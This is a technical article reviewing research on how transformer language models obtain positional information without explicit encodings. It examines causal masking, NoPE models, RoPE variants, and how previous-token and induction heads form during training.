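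The two signals are more closely related than this contest suggests. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Behind RoPE*, prove that nearby positions become more similar in a model with no learned weights at all, as long as it has a causal mask and normalizes its vectors. Take the case where different tokens have perpendicular embeddings. After one layer, the vector at position 5 has the same dot product, about 0.30, with each of the four vectors before it. Normalization then divides by the vectors' lengths, and the earlier vectors are longer. By their formula, the second-layer scores for a query at position 5 are:

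| Key position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.104 | 0.118 | 0.129 | 0.138 | 1.000 |

The scores rise toward the query only because the vectors shrink. At this stage, the similarity pattern is the same shrinking variance, seen after normalization. Later layers can keep one without the other, as in the models of Zuo and colleagues.

These differences are tiny. The previous token leads the one before it by less than 0.01, while the current token leads both by more than 0.8. In Kim and colleagues' simulations, the pattern grew clearer in the third and fourth layers. It was much stronger in a trained 1.5-billion-parameter NoPE model, where learned query and key weights amplified it in the second layer.

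Kim and colleagues argue that the result is neither an absolute nor a relative encoding. It isn't relative because, in the simple averages above, the cosine $\sqrt{j/i}$ depends on the ratio of two positions rather than the distance between them. Positions 5 and 10 are as similar as positions 500 and 1,000, and moving back one position changes the encoding much less late in a text than early on.

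### An induction head that prefers later matches

The mask's signal also reaches induction heads. *'Recency bias' in an induction head*, an undated blog post, examines a two-layer attention-only model from the TransformerLens library. Each test sequence contained A followed by B, then A followed by C, and ended with a third A at position 12. The position of the second A varied, and the post reports averages over 2,000 random sequences for each position.

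When the second A was at positions 4 to 7, the model gave B and C roughly equal probability as the next token. From position 8 on, C became considerably more likely, while the probability of B barely changed. The induction head also attended more to later tokens when the sequence was entirely random and had nothing to match.

This model has position vectors, but removing them from the trained model did not eliminate the upward trend in attention. The trend even persisted, with more noise, after the removal of almost any seven of the eight heads in the first layer. The post attributes it to averages that shrink as they include more tokens. This explains why attention would depend on position, but not why it would increase. The proof by Kim and colleagues gives a reason why later keys would score higher, at least without learned weights.

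The removal test shows that an induction head can acquire a preference for recent tokens that doesn't come from an explicit positional encoding. But the test used random tokens and measured only the slope of the attention, so it doesn't show that the head could still find a match, or that the model could have formed an induction circuit without position vectors.

### Does the mask favor near tokens or early ones?

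Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion from Kim and colleagues. They prove that, in a deep stack of masked attention layers, the first token comes to dominate every position. In the a b c example with even attention, the first token's share of the last position's vector is 0.33 after one layer, 0.61 after two and 0.79 after three. The theorem omits residual connections, which let each position keep its own vector and should slow the process.

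Kim and colleagues look at the logits in one layer, which favor nearby positions, while Wu and colleagues trace the original tokens through all the layers. The two results are compatible because a head can attend mostly to nearby positions whose vectors already consist largely of the earliest tokens.

Wu and colleagues then tested the idea that the mask simulates a positional encoding. They trained two-layer networks on sequences of eight items, each followed by its label, and then one more item to classify. In training, the matching item was either the first or the last of the eight, with equal probability. With sinusoidal vectors or RoPE, the networks learned to favor both ends. With only a causal mask, they learned to favor the first item but not the last. Wu and colleagues argue that a model that had built a real encoding should be able to favor any position.

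This is not quite a fair test of Theorems 1 and 2. The networks had one head per layer and no feed-forward part between the attention layers, so they couldn't turn $1/t$ into $t$ where the construction needs it. The task description also doesn't mention a BOS token. The result is still discouraging evidence about what small models learn in training, because the last item is the one nearest the query, and a previous-token head has to find the nearest token.

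### The same signal in models with RoPE

The causal mask still provides positional information when a model has an explicit encoding. Kim and colleagues found that the mask distorts RoPE's attention patterns, so that logits no longer depend on distance alone. They saw this distortion in Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B, and it disappeared in simulations without the mask.

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, try to measure how much of the positional information comes from the mask. For each head, they fit the attention logits with a separate value for every offset between query and key, then check how much the fit improves when they add the absolute positions of both. The improvement is small in most heads. Absolute position explains at most another 5% of the variation in Llama-3.2-1B, 11% in Qwen-2.5-3B and 24% in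 Mistral-7B.

The causal mask may provide positional information in two ways. The softmax divides by a sum over all visible tokens, and that sum has more terms at later positions. The mask also restricts the first token to attending to itself, so its vector in every layer depends only on its identity. When that token is always BOS, later heads can use it as a fixed reference point, much like the anchor in Kazemnejad and colleagues' construction.

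To separate the two, Ruscio and colleagues removed the mask from the trained models and counted the part of the effect that disappeared as the mask's contribution. For queries at the first five positions, this was 80% of the effect in Qwen, 62% in Llama-3.2-3B and 49% in Mistral. The division is approximate, because removing the mask without retraining also changes the vectors inside the model. The softmax sum also can't change the logits in its own layer, so it can affect this measure only through the outputs of earlier layers.

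The effect of absolute position is concentrated at the start of the text. It falls to about a quarter of its initial size after the first five tokens, halves again after the twelfth, and is small beyond the 25th. The averaging accounts predict this too, since each new token changes a long average less than a short one.

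## Can a model without an encoding find the token just before?

Kazemnejad and colleagues prove that one masked layer can recover the position of every token, which should let a model find position 11 from position 12. Barbero and colleagues prove, in their Proposition 5.2, that a head without positional encoding cannot learn to attend to the previous token. The two results are compatible because the second covers only heads that receive plain token embeddings, which in practice means heads in the first layer.

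### Two copies of one token

As in their theorem on RoPE, Barbero and colleagues require that for any small $\epsilon$, some head give the previous token more than $1-\epsilon$ of its attention, whatever the text.

The sequence BOS, x, x is enough to break a NoPE head. The head computes each key from the token alone, so both copies of x have the same key, and the query at position 3 gives them the same logit $s$. If BOS has the logit $b$, the weight on the previous token is

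$$a_{3,2} = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{b} + 2e^{s}} = \frac{1}{e^{\,b-s}+2} < \frac{1}{2}$$

Longer query and key vectors don't help, because they change both copies' logits equally. The previous token gets an even smaller share of the attention in a longer run of identical tokens. After BOS and 100 copies of x, it gets less than 1%.

The proof assumes a single head, inputs that carry no position, and a pattern that must hold for every possible sequence. The last assumption includes sequences that immediately repeat a token, which are rare in real text, but a first-layer head also fails without repeats. Suppose the tokens before the query are random. The head's weights depend on which tokens they are and not on their order, so on average every earlier position gets the same weight. At position $i$, the previous token's average weight can't exceed $1/(i-1)$, or about 1% at position 100. On real text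 the score can be higher, because a head that attends from "York" to "New" will usually be attending to the previous token without using position.

In their main text, Barbero and colleagues write that NoPE provably cannot construct previous-token patterns, but their appendix limits this to a head operating in isolation. The result depends on the assumption that the inputs carry no positional information. They make no claim about several heads in sequence, and they note that Gemma 7B has a previous-token head in its first layer, where a NoPE model could not have one.

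### What the start token changes

Extra layers don't help a NoPE model find the previous token when all the tokens are identical and there is no distinct BOS, because the model then has the same vector at every position in every layer. Every head therefore gives each visible token a weight of exactly $1/i$ at position $i$ (Proposition 3.2 of *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*). The previous token gets half the attention at position 2 and 1% at position 100.

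Training on such a sequence can't help the model find the previous token. Shifting attention weight between identical values leaves the output unchanged, so the gradients of the query and key matrices are zero.

If the sequence starts with a distinct token (BOS), a first-layer head that attends evenly can record that token's share of the attention, which is $1/t$ at position $t$. The two copies of x in BOS, x, x then enter the second layer with different vectors, so a second-layer head can give them different keys and the counterexample no longer works.

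The BOS share alone is still not quite enough. A logit that rises with the share is highest at BOS, and one that falls with it is highest at the current token, while the previous token lies in between. The feed-forward part of the first layer therefore has to reshape the signal. One way is to turn $1/t$ into both $t$ and $t^2$. If the query at position $i$ contains $(2(i-1), -1)$ and the key at position $j$ contains $(j, j^2)$, their dot product is

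$$2(i-1)j - j^2 = (i-1)^2 - (i-1-j)^2$$

The first term on the right is the same for every key, so it cancels in the softmax. The second is zero at $j = i-1$ and negative everywhere else, and it makes the previous token's logit 1 higher than those of its two neighbors. Multiplying the logits by five gives the previous token about 98.7% of the attention at any position in the text, and larger factors bring its share as close to 100% as desired. With exact arithmetic, a second-layer NoPE head can therefore meet the standard that no first-layer head can, even with repeated tokens, which cause problems for GPT-2's sharpest previous-token head.

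### An induction circuit in three layers

Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, state that a three-layer transformer without positional encoding can implement an induction circuit. In their proof, the first layer recovers positions from the BOS token, using a result from Kazemnejad and colleagues. The other two layers can then work like a two-layer model with absolute position vectors, for which Wang and Sato restate the construction of Bietti and colleagues.

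| Layer | With position vectors | Without an encoding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Previous-token head | Works out positions from BOS |
| 2 | Induction head | Previous-token head |
| 3 | Not needed | Induction head |

The extra layer is needed because a first-layer NoPE head can't record the predecessor. In a model with dozens of layers this costs little.

The result shows that three layers are enough, but it doesn't rule out two, and a rougher circuit does fit into two layers. If the first layer attends evenly, each position stores an average of all the tokens so far. In the sequence A B C D A, the share of A in that average is 1 at the first A, 1/2 at B, 1/3 at C and 1/4 at D. A second-layer head can favor positions with a large share of A and exclude those where the token is A itself. Its highest attention logit then goes to B, the right answer, although no head has attended specifically to the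 previous token.

The same declining scores appear in one of Wang and Sato's proofs, for a second layer above a first layer that attends evenly. The proof treats the resulting attention as practically even, which is reasonable for long texts. If B is at position 100, its score is only 0.0001 higher than the next token's. The shortcut also works badly when A occurs twice. If A is at positions 10 and 100, the token after the second A has a share of 0.020, well below the 0.067 of an unrelated token at position 15.

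### The cost in precision

The three-layer circuit and the two-layer shortcut both depend on the gap between neighboring averages, which is only $1/(t(t+1))$. The table compares this gap with the logit lead that a key needs to get 90% of the weight when all the other keys have equal logits. The fourth column shows how many times the model would have to magnify the gap to produce that lead. The last column shows how many neighboring values of $1/t$ round to the same number in the 16-bit format bf16.

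| Position $t$ | Gap to the next position | Lead needed | Magnification | Positions per bf16 value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.009 | 4.4 | 480 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 6.8 | 69,000 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | 9.1 | 9.1 million | about 8 |
| 10,000 | 0.00000001 | 11.4 | 1.1 billion | about 48 |

Neighboring positions start to round to the same value at around position 180 in bf16, but not until well past 10 million in 32-bit numbers. The limit for a real model is less strict than the table suggests, because a head writes a whole vector. If the vector's entries are different multiples of $1/t$, they don't all round to shared values at the same positions. Several heads together can also store more detail than one.

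The feed-forward step is harder. The version with $t$ and $t^2$ breaks down in bf16, which can't exactly represent many whole numbers above 256 and represents only every fourth one near 1,000. Sines and cosines of $t$ would avoid large numbers, but the network would have to compute them from $1/t$, which lies between 0.001 and 0.002 for all positions from 501 to 1,000. Kazemnejad and colleagues' proof relies here on the universal approximation theorem, by which a wide enough network can approximate any continuous function. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the network will be of a practical size or that training will find it, which Barbero and colleagues consider a practical limitation.

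Uneven attention is another source of error. At position 1,000, a 0.1% change in the weight on BOS moves the estimated position by one. If the counting head uses the same query everywhere, each new token adds a positive term to the softmax sum, so the BOS share falls at every step whatever the text contains. The estimate may then be wrong by fifty places and still put the tokens in the right order. But if the queries vary slightly from token to token, the estimates can put two neighboring tokens in the wrong order.

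For this reason, the position probes of Haviv and colleagues don't settle whether a NoPE model can find the previous token. The probes' error was measured as the average distance between the predicted and the true position. A probe can have a small average error and still confuse neighboring tokens, and one with a large error could still order nearby tokens correctly if they all share that error.

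A model with limited precision can still do the task in principle, even in texts of unlimited length. Nowak and colleagues show that fixed-precision NoPE transformers can recognize any "star-free" pattern, including "the token before the last one was A", if the connections between layers can be chosen freely. But the result depends on how floating-point numbers round when attention adds its terms from left to right. A new token's contribution may be too small to change the denominator of the softmax but still change the numerator, which gives the head an extra kind of memory. Their upper bound implies that transformers with a modified form of attention that lacks this effect can't recognize the pattern. A trained language model is unlikely to rely on such a delicate rounding effect.

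So a NoPE model could plausibly have a sharp previous-token head over the first hundred tokens and a blurred one later.

### What trained models show

No one seems to have published previous-token scores for language models trained entirely without an encoding. The nearest measurements come from hybrid models, which alternate NoPE layers with layers that only look at recent tokens. Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, compare the two kinds of layer before training. If attention is even and the values are unrelated, the outputs of a full NoPE layer at positions $j < i$ have a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{j/i}$, while a layer with a window of $w$ tokens gives $1-d/w$ at a distance of $d$ tokens, up to $w$. Neighbors at position 1,000 have a similarity of 0.9995 in the full layer. With a window of 64, neighbors have a similarity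 of 0.984 at any position. Dawes and colleagues found that in untrained models, the full layer's outputs became too similar to tell most distances apart in long texts.

Dawes and colleagues then trained hybrids with up to 350 million parameters. The logits in the NoPE layers hardly depended on distance at first, but soon became higher for nearby tokens. When the local layers also had no encoding and their windows were large, this pattern became erratic and the models trained badly. Dawes and colleagues take this as a sign that the NoPE layers need a local signal from elsewhere. That can't be true of every NoPE model, since Haviv and colleagues successfully trained theirs on sequences of up to 2,048 tokens. The hybrid results also don't show whether any head finds the previous token, because they average over heads and mainly compare offset 1 with offset 4,096. A head that attends more to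 recent tokens may still be unable to separate offset 1 from offset 2.

Perplexity is a more indirect clue. Among the two-billion-parameter models that Barbero and colleagues trained, the one without an encoding (NoPE) had a perplexity of 4.859 on Wikipedia, against 4.463 with RoPE. Rotating only the fastest quarter of the pairs lowered it to 4.530, which closed 83% of the gap, and the same change closed 66% on their second dataset. Previous-token heads rely mainly on these fast pairs, so we would expect this improvement if the NoPE model lacked good previous-token heads. However, rotating only the slower three quarters closed the whole gap on Wikipedia, so fast rotations can't be the only way to close it.

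*Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) measures how widely heads spread their attention, using the entropy of the weights:

$$H_i = -\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} \ln a_{ij}$$

The entropy of a head's attention is zero if the head attends to one token and $\ln i$ if it attends evenly to all $i$. The average entropy across heads rises at the lengths where NoPE models stop working, and the same happens with RoPE. Previous-token heads that spread their attention over more tokens would raise the average, but so would induction heads that lose their match, and we can't distinguish these two effects from the average alone.

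The missing experiment is to give a trained NoPE model random tokens after BOS and measure every head's attention weight at offset 1, separately for each layer and position. First-layer heads should score no better than chance. A later head with a weight near 1 at position 50 would show that training can produce something like the three-layer circuit, and its weight at positions 500 and 1,000 would show how much precision matters. Repeating the test with runs of one token after BOS would show whether the head uses position or avoids the current token by recognizing it. If no head scores well but the model still completes repeated random sequences, it must be using another method, perhaps one like the two-layer shortcut.

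## Are late positions learned as well as early ones?

Without an encoding, the signal that separates neighboring tokens weakens as the text gets longer. With absolute position vectors, position 200 has as distinct a vector as position 10. But if the vectors are unrelated to one another, the model must learn a separate link from each position to the one before it, and the later links get less training. With a relative encoding, what the model learns at one position also applies at the others. This is the main argument for relative encodings within the training length.

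### Why late links grow slowly

Bietti and colleagues calculated how much one gradient step strengthens each link. Their training sequences imitate the character statistics of Shakespeare, except that within a sequence, each of a few trigger characters is always followed by the same character. For the calculation, they make all characters equally likely and use a single trigger, A, which appears twice, the second time at the end. The model has to predict B, the character that followed A the first time. The second layer has already taken its own gradient steps, while first-layer attention is still spread evenly.

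If B is at position $t$, the useful link runs from $t$ to $t-1$. After one step, its strength is approximately

$$p_t^\top W p_{t-1} \approx C\,\frac{1}{t}\left(1-\frac{1}{t}\right) P(\text{A first appears at } t-1)$$

where $C$ is the same for every position. The formula omits terms that become negligible in a large vocabulary.

The factors containing $1/t$ come from the softmax. At the start of training, position $t$ gives each of its $t$ visible tokens a weight of $1/t$. Raising one logit by a small amount $\delta$ raises that token's weight by about $\delta\,(1/t)(1-1/t)$, which is $0.09\,\delta$ at position 10 and about $0.005\,\delta$ at position 200. The same change to a link therefore improves the prediction less at a late position, and the gradient is smaller by the same factor.

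The probability measures how often each link is trained. In the simplified setting, A's first appearance is equally likely almost anywhere, so the probability is nearly the same for early and late links. In the experiments, A can occur many times, and its first appearance usually comes early. Later copies matter less, because the induction head needs only one good record to copy from. Bietti and colleagues suggest that this is why early links formed faster in training.

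Suppose each character independently has a 1 in 65 chance of being A, since the vocabulary has 65 characters.

| Factor | $t = 10$ | $t = 200$ |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weight, $1/t$ | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| $1 - 1/t$ | 0.9 | 0.995 |
| Chance that A first appears at $t-1$ | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| Product | 0.0012 | 0.0000036 |

The link at position 10 becomes about 340 times as strong as the one at position 200. The softmax accounts for a factor of 18 and the data for a factor of 19.

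Without interference, position 199 would still get the highest score from position 200, as the formula predicts, and a large enough step would focus the head correctly there too. But the random position vectors overlap by about 0.09, so the link learned at position 10 also changes the score between positions 200 and 9 by about 0.0001, some 30 times the strength of position 200's own link. Because the early links are so much stronger, a late position can attend to an early one. In a trained model with three triggers per sequence, Bietti and colleagues still found weaker links at late positions.

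### One link for all positions

Wang and Sato repeat the calculation with a relative encoding. They give each offset $\Delta$ a random, frozen vector $r_\Delta$ and add it to the keys only:

$$s_{ij} = e(z_i)^\top W\,\big(e(z_j) + r_{i-j}\big)$$

The query is the plain token embedding. To attend to the previous token, the head needs

$$W = \sum_v e(v)\, r_1^\top$$

with one term for each character $v$ in the vocabulary. Each term links a character to "one token back", and none of them depends on the position. A sequence with B at position 10 and another with B at position 200 now strengthen the same link.

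In their theorem, the strength of this link after one step is a sum over all positions, with the same factors as in the absolute case. The rare late examples add little to the sum, but late positions benefit from all the early ones. The model does have to divide its practice among characters, because each sequence trains only the link of its own B. With the numbers from the table, the link for each character reaches about 0.00064. That is about half the absolute link at position 10, but about 180 times the one at position 200. (The final formula in the paper omits the division among characters, which makes no difference to how positions compare.)

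Wang and Sato conclude that the head attends to the previous token with consistent strength at any length, but only the logit is constant. The attention weight falls as the text grows, because the softmax spreads over more keys. In their hand-built model, where the previous token's logit is 1 and the others are 0, the previous token gets 23% of the weight at position 10 and 1.3% at position 200.

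Such a weak head also makes the second layer favor early pairs. If B followed A at position 10 and C followed A at position 200, B's match score is 0.23 and C's is 0.02. Scaling up the weights removes the difference. A relative encoding therefore gives every position the same link, but training must still make that link strong enough for the longest texts.

### The test at 256 characters

Wang and Sato then trained two-layer models with each encoding on this task, using sequences of 256 characters with five triggers. They trained for 1,000 steps of 512 sequences and computed the loss only on the characters that follow triggers. They then measured the share of desired links for which the right partner had the highest score. The relative model stored over 90% of its links, but the absolute model failed to store most of its links beyond position 128, even though every training sequence included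 those positions.

The absolute model's result counts one link per position and the relative model's counts one per character, so the relative model's 90% can't be split into early and late positions. The measure also doesn't show by how much the correct partner outscores the others, and therefore how much attention it gets.

More training might have filled some of the gaps, since the absolute model of Bietti and colleagues eventually predicted almost perfectly on sequences of the same length. But a model can predict well without learning every link. Once the early links work, most predictions are right, and little error remains to train the late ones.

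In a second experiment, Wang and Sato trained on 128 characters and tested on 256. They measured accuracy on the characters that follow a trigger's second and later appearances. The paper describes the head score as an attention score in one place and as the share of stored links in another.

| Encoding | Accuracy, first 128 positions | Accuracy, all 256 | Head score, first 128 | Head score, all 256 |
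|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 82.8% | 79.3% | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Relative | 87.3% | 89.7% | 0.95 | 0.93 |

In the attention maps, too, the absolute model stops attending to the previous token after about position 100, while the relative model continues throughout. The relative head sometimes attends to the current token, which Wang and Sato attribute to an unwanted link with $r_0$ that their proof also predicts.

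The absolute model's accuracy fell surprisingly little, given that it had never trained on a position beyond 128. If both halves contain the same number of predictions, it still got about 76% right in the second half. This is probably because a trigger at position 200 has usually also appeared before position 100, where the links work. The induction head can copy from that early pair, since its own match doesn't depend on position.

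The missing links therefore matter mainly for triggers that first appear late. If characters are drawn independently, a character that makes up 5% of the text has a 0.14% chance of not appearing in the first 128 positions, and one that makes up 1/65 of the text has a 14% chance. Wang and Sato call sequences with late first appearances contrived, but a long document often introduces a name halfway through, and a model without late links would have trouble repeating it.

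### How far the result carries

Neither these experiments nor the theorem covers RoPE. The argument about shared practice should still apply, because a rotary head uses the same learned query and key directions at every position, so a gradient from position 10 also changes the directions used at position 200. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026), models trained with learned relative encodings on 128-token sequences developed one first-layer head that copies from one token back and another that copies from two back, both with sharp attention. This supports the claim that relative encodings work in practice, but doesn't show that absolute vectors would have done worse.

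The absolute half depends heavily on the choice of vectors. Random, frozen ones are the worst case for sharing, because their links are independent. Sinusoidal vectors behave differently. With a single sine-cosine pair of speed $\omega$, a link learned at position $t$ adds the following to the score between any two positions $i$ and $j$:

$$(p_i \cdot p_t)(p_{t-1}\cdot p_j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\cos\big(\omega(i-j-1)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos\big(\omega(i+j+1-2t)\big)$$

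The first term peaks at offset 1 for every $i$, whichever positions the model trained on. The second depends on $t$ and nearly cancels when averaged over many positions. If $\omega = 1$ and the model trains equally on positions 2 to 64 and no others, the average score is within 0.01 of 0.5 both between positions 200 and 199 and between positions 10 and 9. The average score between position 200 and itself is only about 0.27. For sine-cosine pairs that rotate slowly, the second term doesn't cancel over so short a range, but the fast pairs do most to separate neighboring positions. So a head with sinusoidal vectors could learn late positions largely from early examples.

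*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) notes that learned vectors have no built-in structure of this kind. Training can still create it. A reader of the post *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* suggests that the helix lets the model express "look back N tokens" as a general operation. If so, training at one position would also help at the others.

Results on synthetic tasks don't settle whether late positions are learned as well as early ones. Bietti and colleagues also trained a version of their model with learnable embeddings, normalization and a nonlinear feed-forward layer. They report that it stored links in much the same way as the simplified model, but they don't discuss late positions separately. In *Selective Induction Heads* (2025), three-layer transformers with learned position vectors had to infer from context which earlier tokens mattered. Their attention maps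 matched a hand-built solution, so training can find the right pattern with learned vectors, at least on that task.

The training objective also exaggerates the gap. In these experiments, the previous-token head receives a training signal only when it helps to complete a repeated pair. In ordinary language modeling, the last two tokens together predict the next one better than the last token alone, whether at position 10 or position 900. A previous-token head is therefore useful at every position, even without a repetition, which should give late links far more training signal. The factor of $1/t$ would remain, since it comes from the softmax.

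A fairer test would place the first triggers evenly along the sequence and compare random, sinusoidal and learned position vectors with RoPE. If the models with absolute encodings still missed late positions, the cause would be the encoding rather than the data. There is strong evidence that models with unrelated position vectors learn late links slowly, but much weaker evidence that GPT-2 or a model with sinusoidal vectors does too.

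### Tokens the model never trained on

Wang and Sato also remark that if a sequence contains tokens from outside the training distribution, only the model with absolute vectors can attend to the previous token effectively. They report no experiment on this.

The relative model fails on characters it wasn't trained on because its query is the current token's embedding, and $W$ has a link only for characters that occurred in training. A new character's embedding is nearly perpendicular to the embeddings of those characters, so every offset gets a logit near zero and attention spreads evenly. In the absolute model, the link joins two position vectors, so it works regardless of which characters are at those positions but fails at positions the model wasn't trained on.

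The advantage applies only to the first step of the circuit. When the new character follows a familiar trigger, the absolute model records the trigger correctly, and its induction head can find the record. But the output matrix also stores one link per character and has none for the new character, so the circuit can't predict it.

This seems compatible with the finding that rotary previous-token heads still work on random tokens, because those tests used familiar tokens from the model's vocabulary and only put them in an unfamiliar order. Wang and Sato's relative model should pass such a test too, since it has a link for every familiar character.

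The embeddings also differ. Wang and Sato use nearly perpendicular embeddings, which have no common part that a shared link could use, whereas token embeddings in Gemma and Llama share a common part, $c$. If every embedding in the relative model were $c$ plus a part of its own, the 65 links would add up along $c$ to a single strong link from $c$ to $r_1$. A new character whose embedding contained $c$ could then use that link immediately. Qwen2.5 adds a learned constant to every query, so even a token with an unusual embedding would receive it. Finding out whether a RoPE head works on unfamiliar tokens would take a different test, on vocabulary entries that never occurred in the training data.

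## Does an explicit encoding make the circuit form sooner?

A NoPE model with a BOS token and enough layers can represent a previous-token head, but training may take a long time to find one. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues accept that a NoPE model can express everything a RoPE model can, but argue that positional attention patterns develop much more slowly without an encoding.

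### A measure of positional preference

To make the argument precise, they define a head's positional bias. Each pair of a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$ gets a fixed number $c_{ij}$, and the numbers for each query add up to zero. The bias is

$$A^c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{j\le i} c_{ij}\,a_{ij}$$

The choice of $c_{ij}$ sets the pattern to look for. For a previous-token head, $c_{ij}$ can be 1 at offset 1 and $-1/(i-1)$ at each of the other visible tokens. The query at position $i$ then contributes

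$$\frac{i\,a_{i,i-1}-1}{i-1}$$

to the sum. This is 0 if attention is even and 1 if all of it goes to the previous token. At position 10, a head that gives the previous token half of its attention contributes 0.44. For this pattern, the measure is essentially the previous-token score, rescaled so that even attention scores zero.

Early in training, the important quantity is the gradient of $A^c$, which measures how strongly the bias responds to small changes in the query and key matrices. If this gradient is small, a head that attends evenly needs many steps or a strong training signal from the loss to become a previous-token head.

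### Why even attention tends to stay even

Theorem 3.4 of the paper limits both the bias and its gradient in a newly initialized NoPE model. It starts from the spread of the vectors $h_j$ that enter a layer, which is the largest distance between any vector and an average that includes it:

$$\Delta = \max_{j \le i}\,\lVert \bar h_i - h_j \rVert, \qquad \bar h_i = \frac{1}{i}\sum_{j\le i} h_j$$

If the spread in the first layer is at most a small number $\epsilon$, then in every layer the spread, the bias and the gradient of the bias are each at most a constant times $\epsilon$. The constants depend on the architecture but not on the length of the text.

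The proof goes one layer at a time. When the vectors are nearly equal, the keys are nearly equal too, and so are the logits. The softmax can't magnify these differences. If every logit is within 0.01 of the average, at most 0.5% of the attention can move away from an even spread, so at position 100 the previous token gets between 0.5% and 1.5%. The head's outputs are then averages of nearly equal values, so they are nearly equal too. The rest of the layer can increase the remaining differences only by a limited factor, so the next layer also receives nearly equal vectors.

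That factor compounds with depth. Even if each layer only doubled the limit, the constant for a 24-layer model like the one in the paper's experiments would be about 8 million, so the theorem guarantees very little unless $\epsilon$ is tiny.

A bigger problem is that the theorem, though valid, rests on a premise that doesn't describe the first layer of this model. Gelberg and colleagues reason that token embeddings start out nearly equal because their entries are small random numbers. With 896 entries and a standard deviation of 0.02, an embedding has a length of about 0.6. But the model normalizes vectors before attention, and the proof uses the normalized length, which is $\sqrt{896}$, or about 30. Random vectors of that length are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the spread is also about 30.

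A simpler argument leads to much the same conclusion. At these settings, the initial logits have a standard deviation of roughly 0.36, enough to give one token about 40% more weight than another. But in a first-layer NoPE head, the extra weight goes to particular tokens regardless of their position. Only later layers receive vectors that depend on position, and those vectors differ very little between neighboring positions.

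RoPE heads don't start with this problem. Proposition 3.3 shows that even on a sequence of one repeated token, a RoPE head has some positional bias with a nonzero gradient, unless every pair of dimensions has a zero query or a zero key. But the proof sets $c_{ij}$ to match the head's existing uneven pattern, so it doesn't show that the gradient points toward offset 1. Identical tokens also share one query and one key, and real previous-token heads only approximate this after training.

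### Gradients and loss curves

The measured gradients are better evidence than the theorem. Gelberg and colleagues found that, in newly initialized models, the average size of the gradient toward previous-token attention was far larger with RoPE than without it in every layer, and the difference grew with depth. They found the same for attention to the current position.

These gradients describe how easily a head could change, but whether it does depends on the loss. They also apply only to the first few updates, and a NoPE model may become much more responsive later, once its early layers carry a usable position signal.

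The team then trained models with 494 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, in sequences of 1,024 tokens. Throughout training, the loss was lower with RoPE than without any encoding. The final perplexity was 21.72 with RoPE and 23.77 without, a difference in loss of 0.09 nats per token. When the team removed RoPE halfway through training, the final perplexity was 22.42.

The paper reports no previous-token or induction scores for these models. A lower loss curve could mean that the RoPE model formed its induction circuit earlier, formed a sharper one, or was better at something unrelated to copying.

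### Which rotations close the gap?

Barbero and colleagues also compared final perplexities, but they varied which pairs of dimensions rotate. In their p-RoPE, only a fraction $p$ of the pairs rotate, starting with the fastest, so $p=0$ is NoPE and $p=1$ is ordinary RoPE. They trained one set of two-billion-parameter Gemma models on English Wikipedia and another on FlanV2, a collection of instructions and responses. Each model trained for 10,000 steps on sequences of 8,192 tokens. The table also gives the share of the gap between NoPE and ordinary RoPE that each variant closed.

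| Pairs that rotate | Wikipedia | Gap closed | FlanV2 | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (NoPE) | 4.859 | 0% | 6.643 | 0% |
| Fastest quarter | 4.530 | 83% | 6.511 | 66% |
| Fastest three quarters | 4.441 | 105% | 6.442 | 100% |
| Slowest three quarters | 4.459 | 101% | 6.468 | 87% |
| All (RoPE) | 4.463 | 100% | 6.443 | 100% |
| All, with base 500,000 | 4.449 | 104% | 6.459 | 92% |

The fastest quarter of the pairs complete a rotation about every 6 to 60 tokens, so they can distinguish neighboring tokens but can't locate a token thousands of positions back. These pairs account for a large share of the gap, which fits the idea that NoPE models mainly lack good previous-token heads.

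But the shares of the fastest quarter and the slowest three quarters add up to well over 100% on both datasets, so each group must be able to partly replace the other. Other heads, such as those that attend to their own position, also use fast rotations. A previous-token head can lower perplexity even when no induction head uses its output. The result is consistent with the previous-token account, but confirming that account would require counting heads in each model.

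The best variant on both datasets suits both steps of the circuit. It keeps the fast rotations for finding offset 1 and leaves the slowest quarter of the pairs unrotated, so a head can use those to match content at any distance. But it beats ordinary RoPE by only 0.02 on Wikipedia and 0.001 on FlanV2. Raising the base to 500,000 helped on one dataset and hurt on the other, which suggests that differences this small mean little.

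These runs, like those of Gelberg and colleagues, are weak evidence about speed, because a model that scores worse after a fixed number of steps may be learning the same thing more slowly or may never learn it equally well.

### Turning the position vectors up and down

Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, measured induction heads while varying the position signal. They trained five versions of GPT-2 small on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, for 4,000 iterations. In each version, they multiplied the learned position vectors by a fixed strength between 0 and 2 before adding them to the token embeddings, so a strength of 0 gives a NoPE model.

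They counted a head as an induction head if it attended more to the token right after an earlier copy of the current token than to any other token within ten places of that copy. The induction score is the share of the head's total attention that goes to tokens right after such a copy.

| Strength | Perplexity | Heads counted | Average induction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8 | 6 | 0.0010 |
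| 0.5 | 19.8 | 25 | 0.0006 |
| 1 | 19.8 | 20 | 0.0024 |
| 1.5 | 19.7 | 15 | 0.0038 |
| 2 | 19.8 | 13 | 0.0055 |

The scores look tiny partly because of how the study computes them. Each test prompt contains 500 tokens in random order, followed by the same 500 again. Perfectly even attention scores about 0.0007 on these prompts, as the untrained model did, and a perfect induction head scores about 0.5. The NoPE model's score of 0.0010 is barely above that of even attention. Six of its 144 heads pass the test, but about seven would pass by chance because the test compares 21 places.

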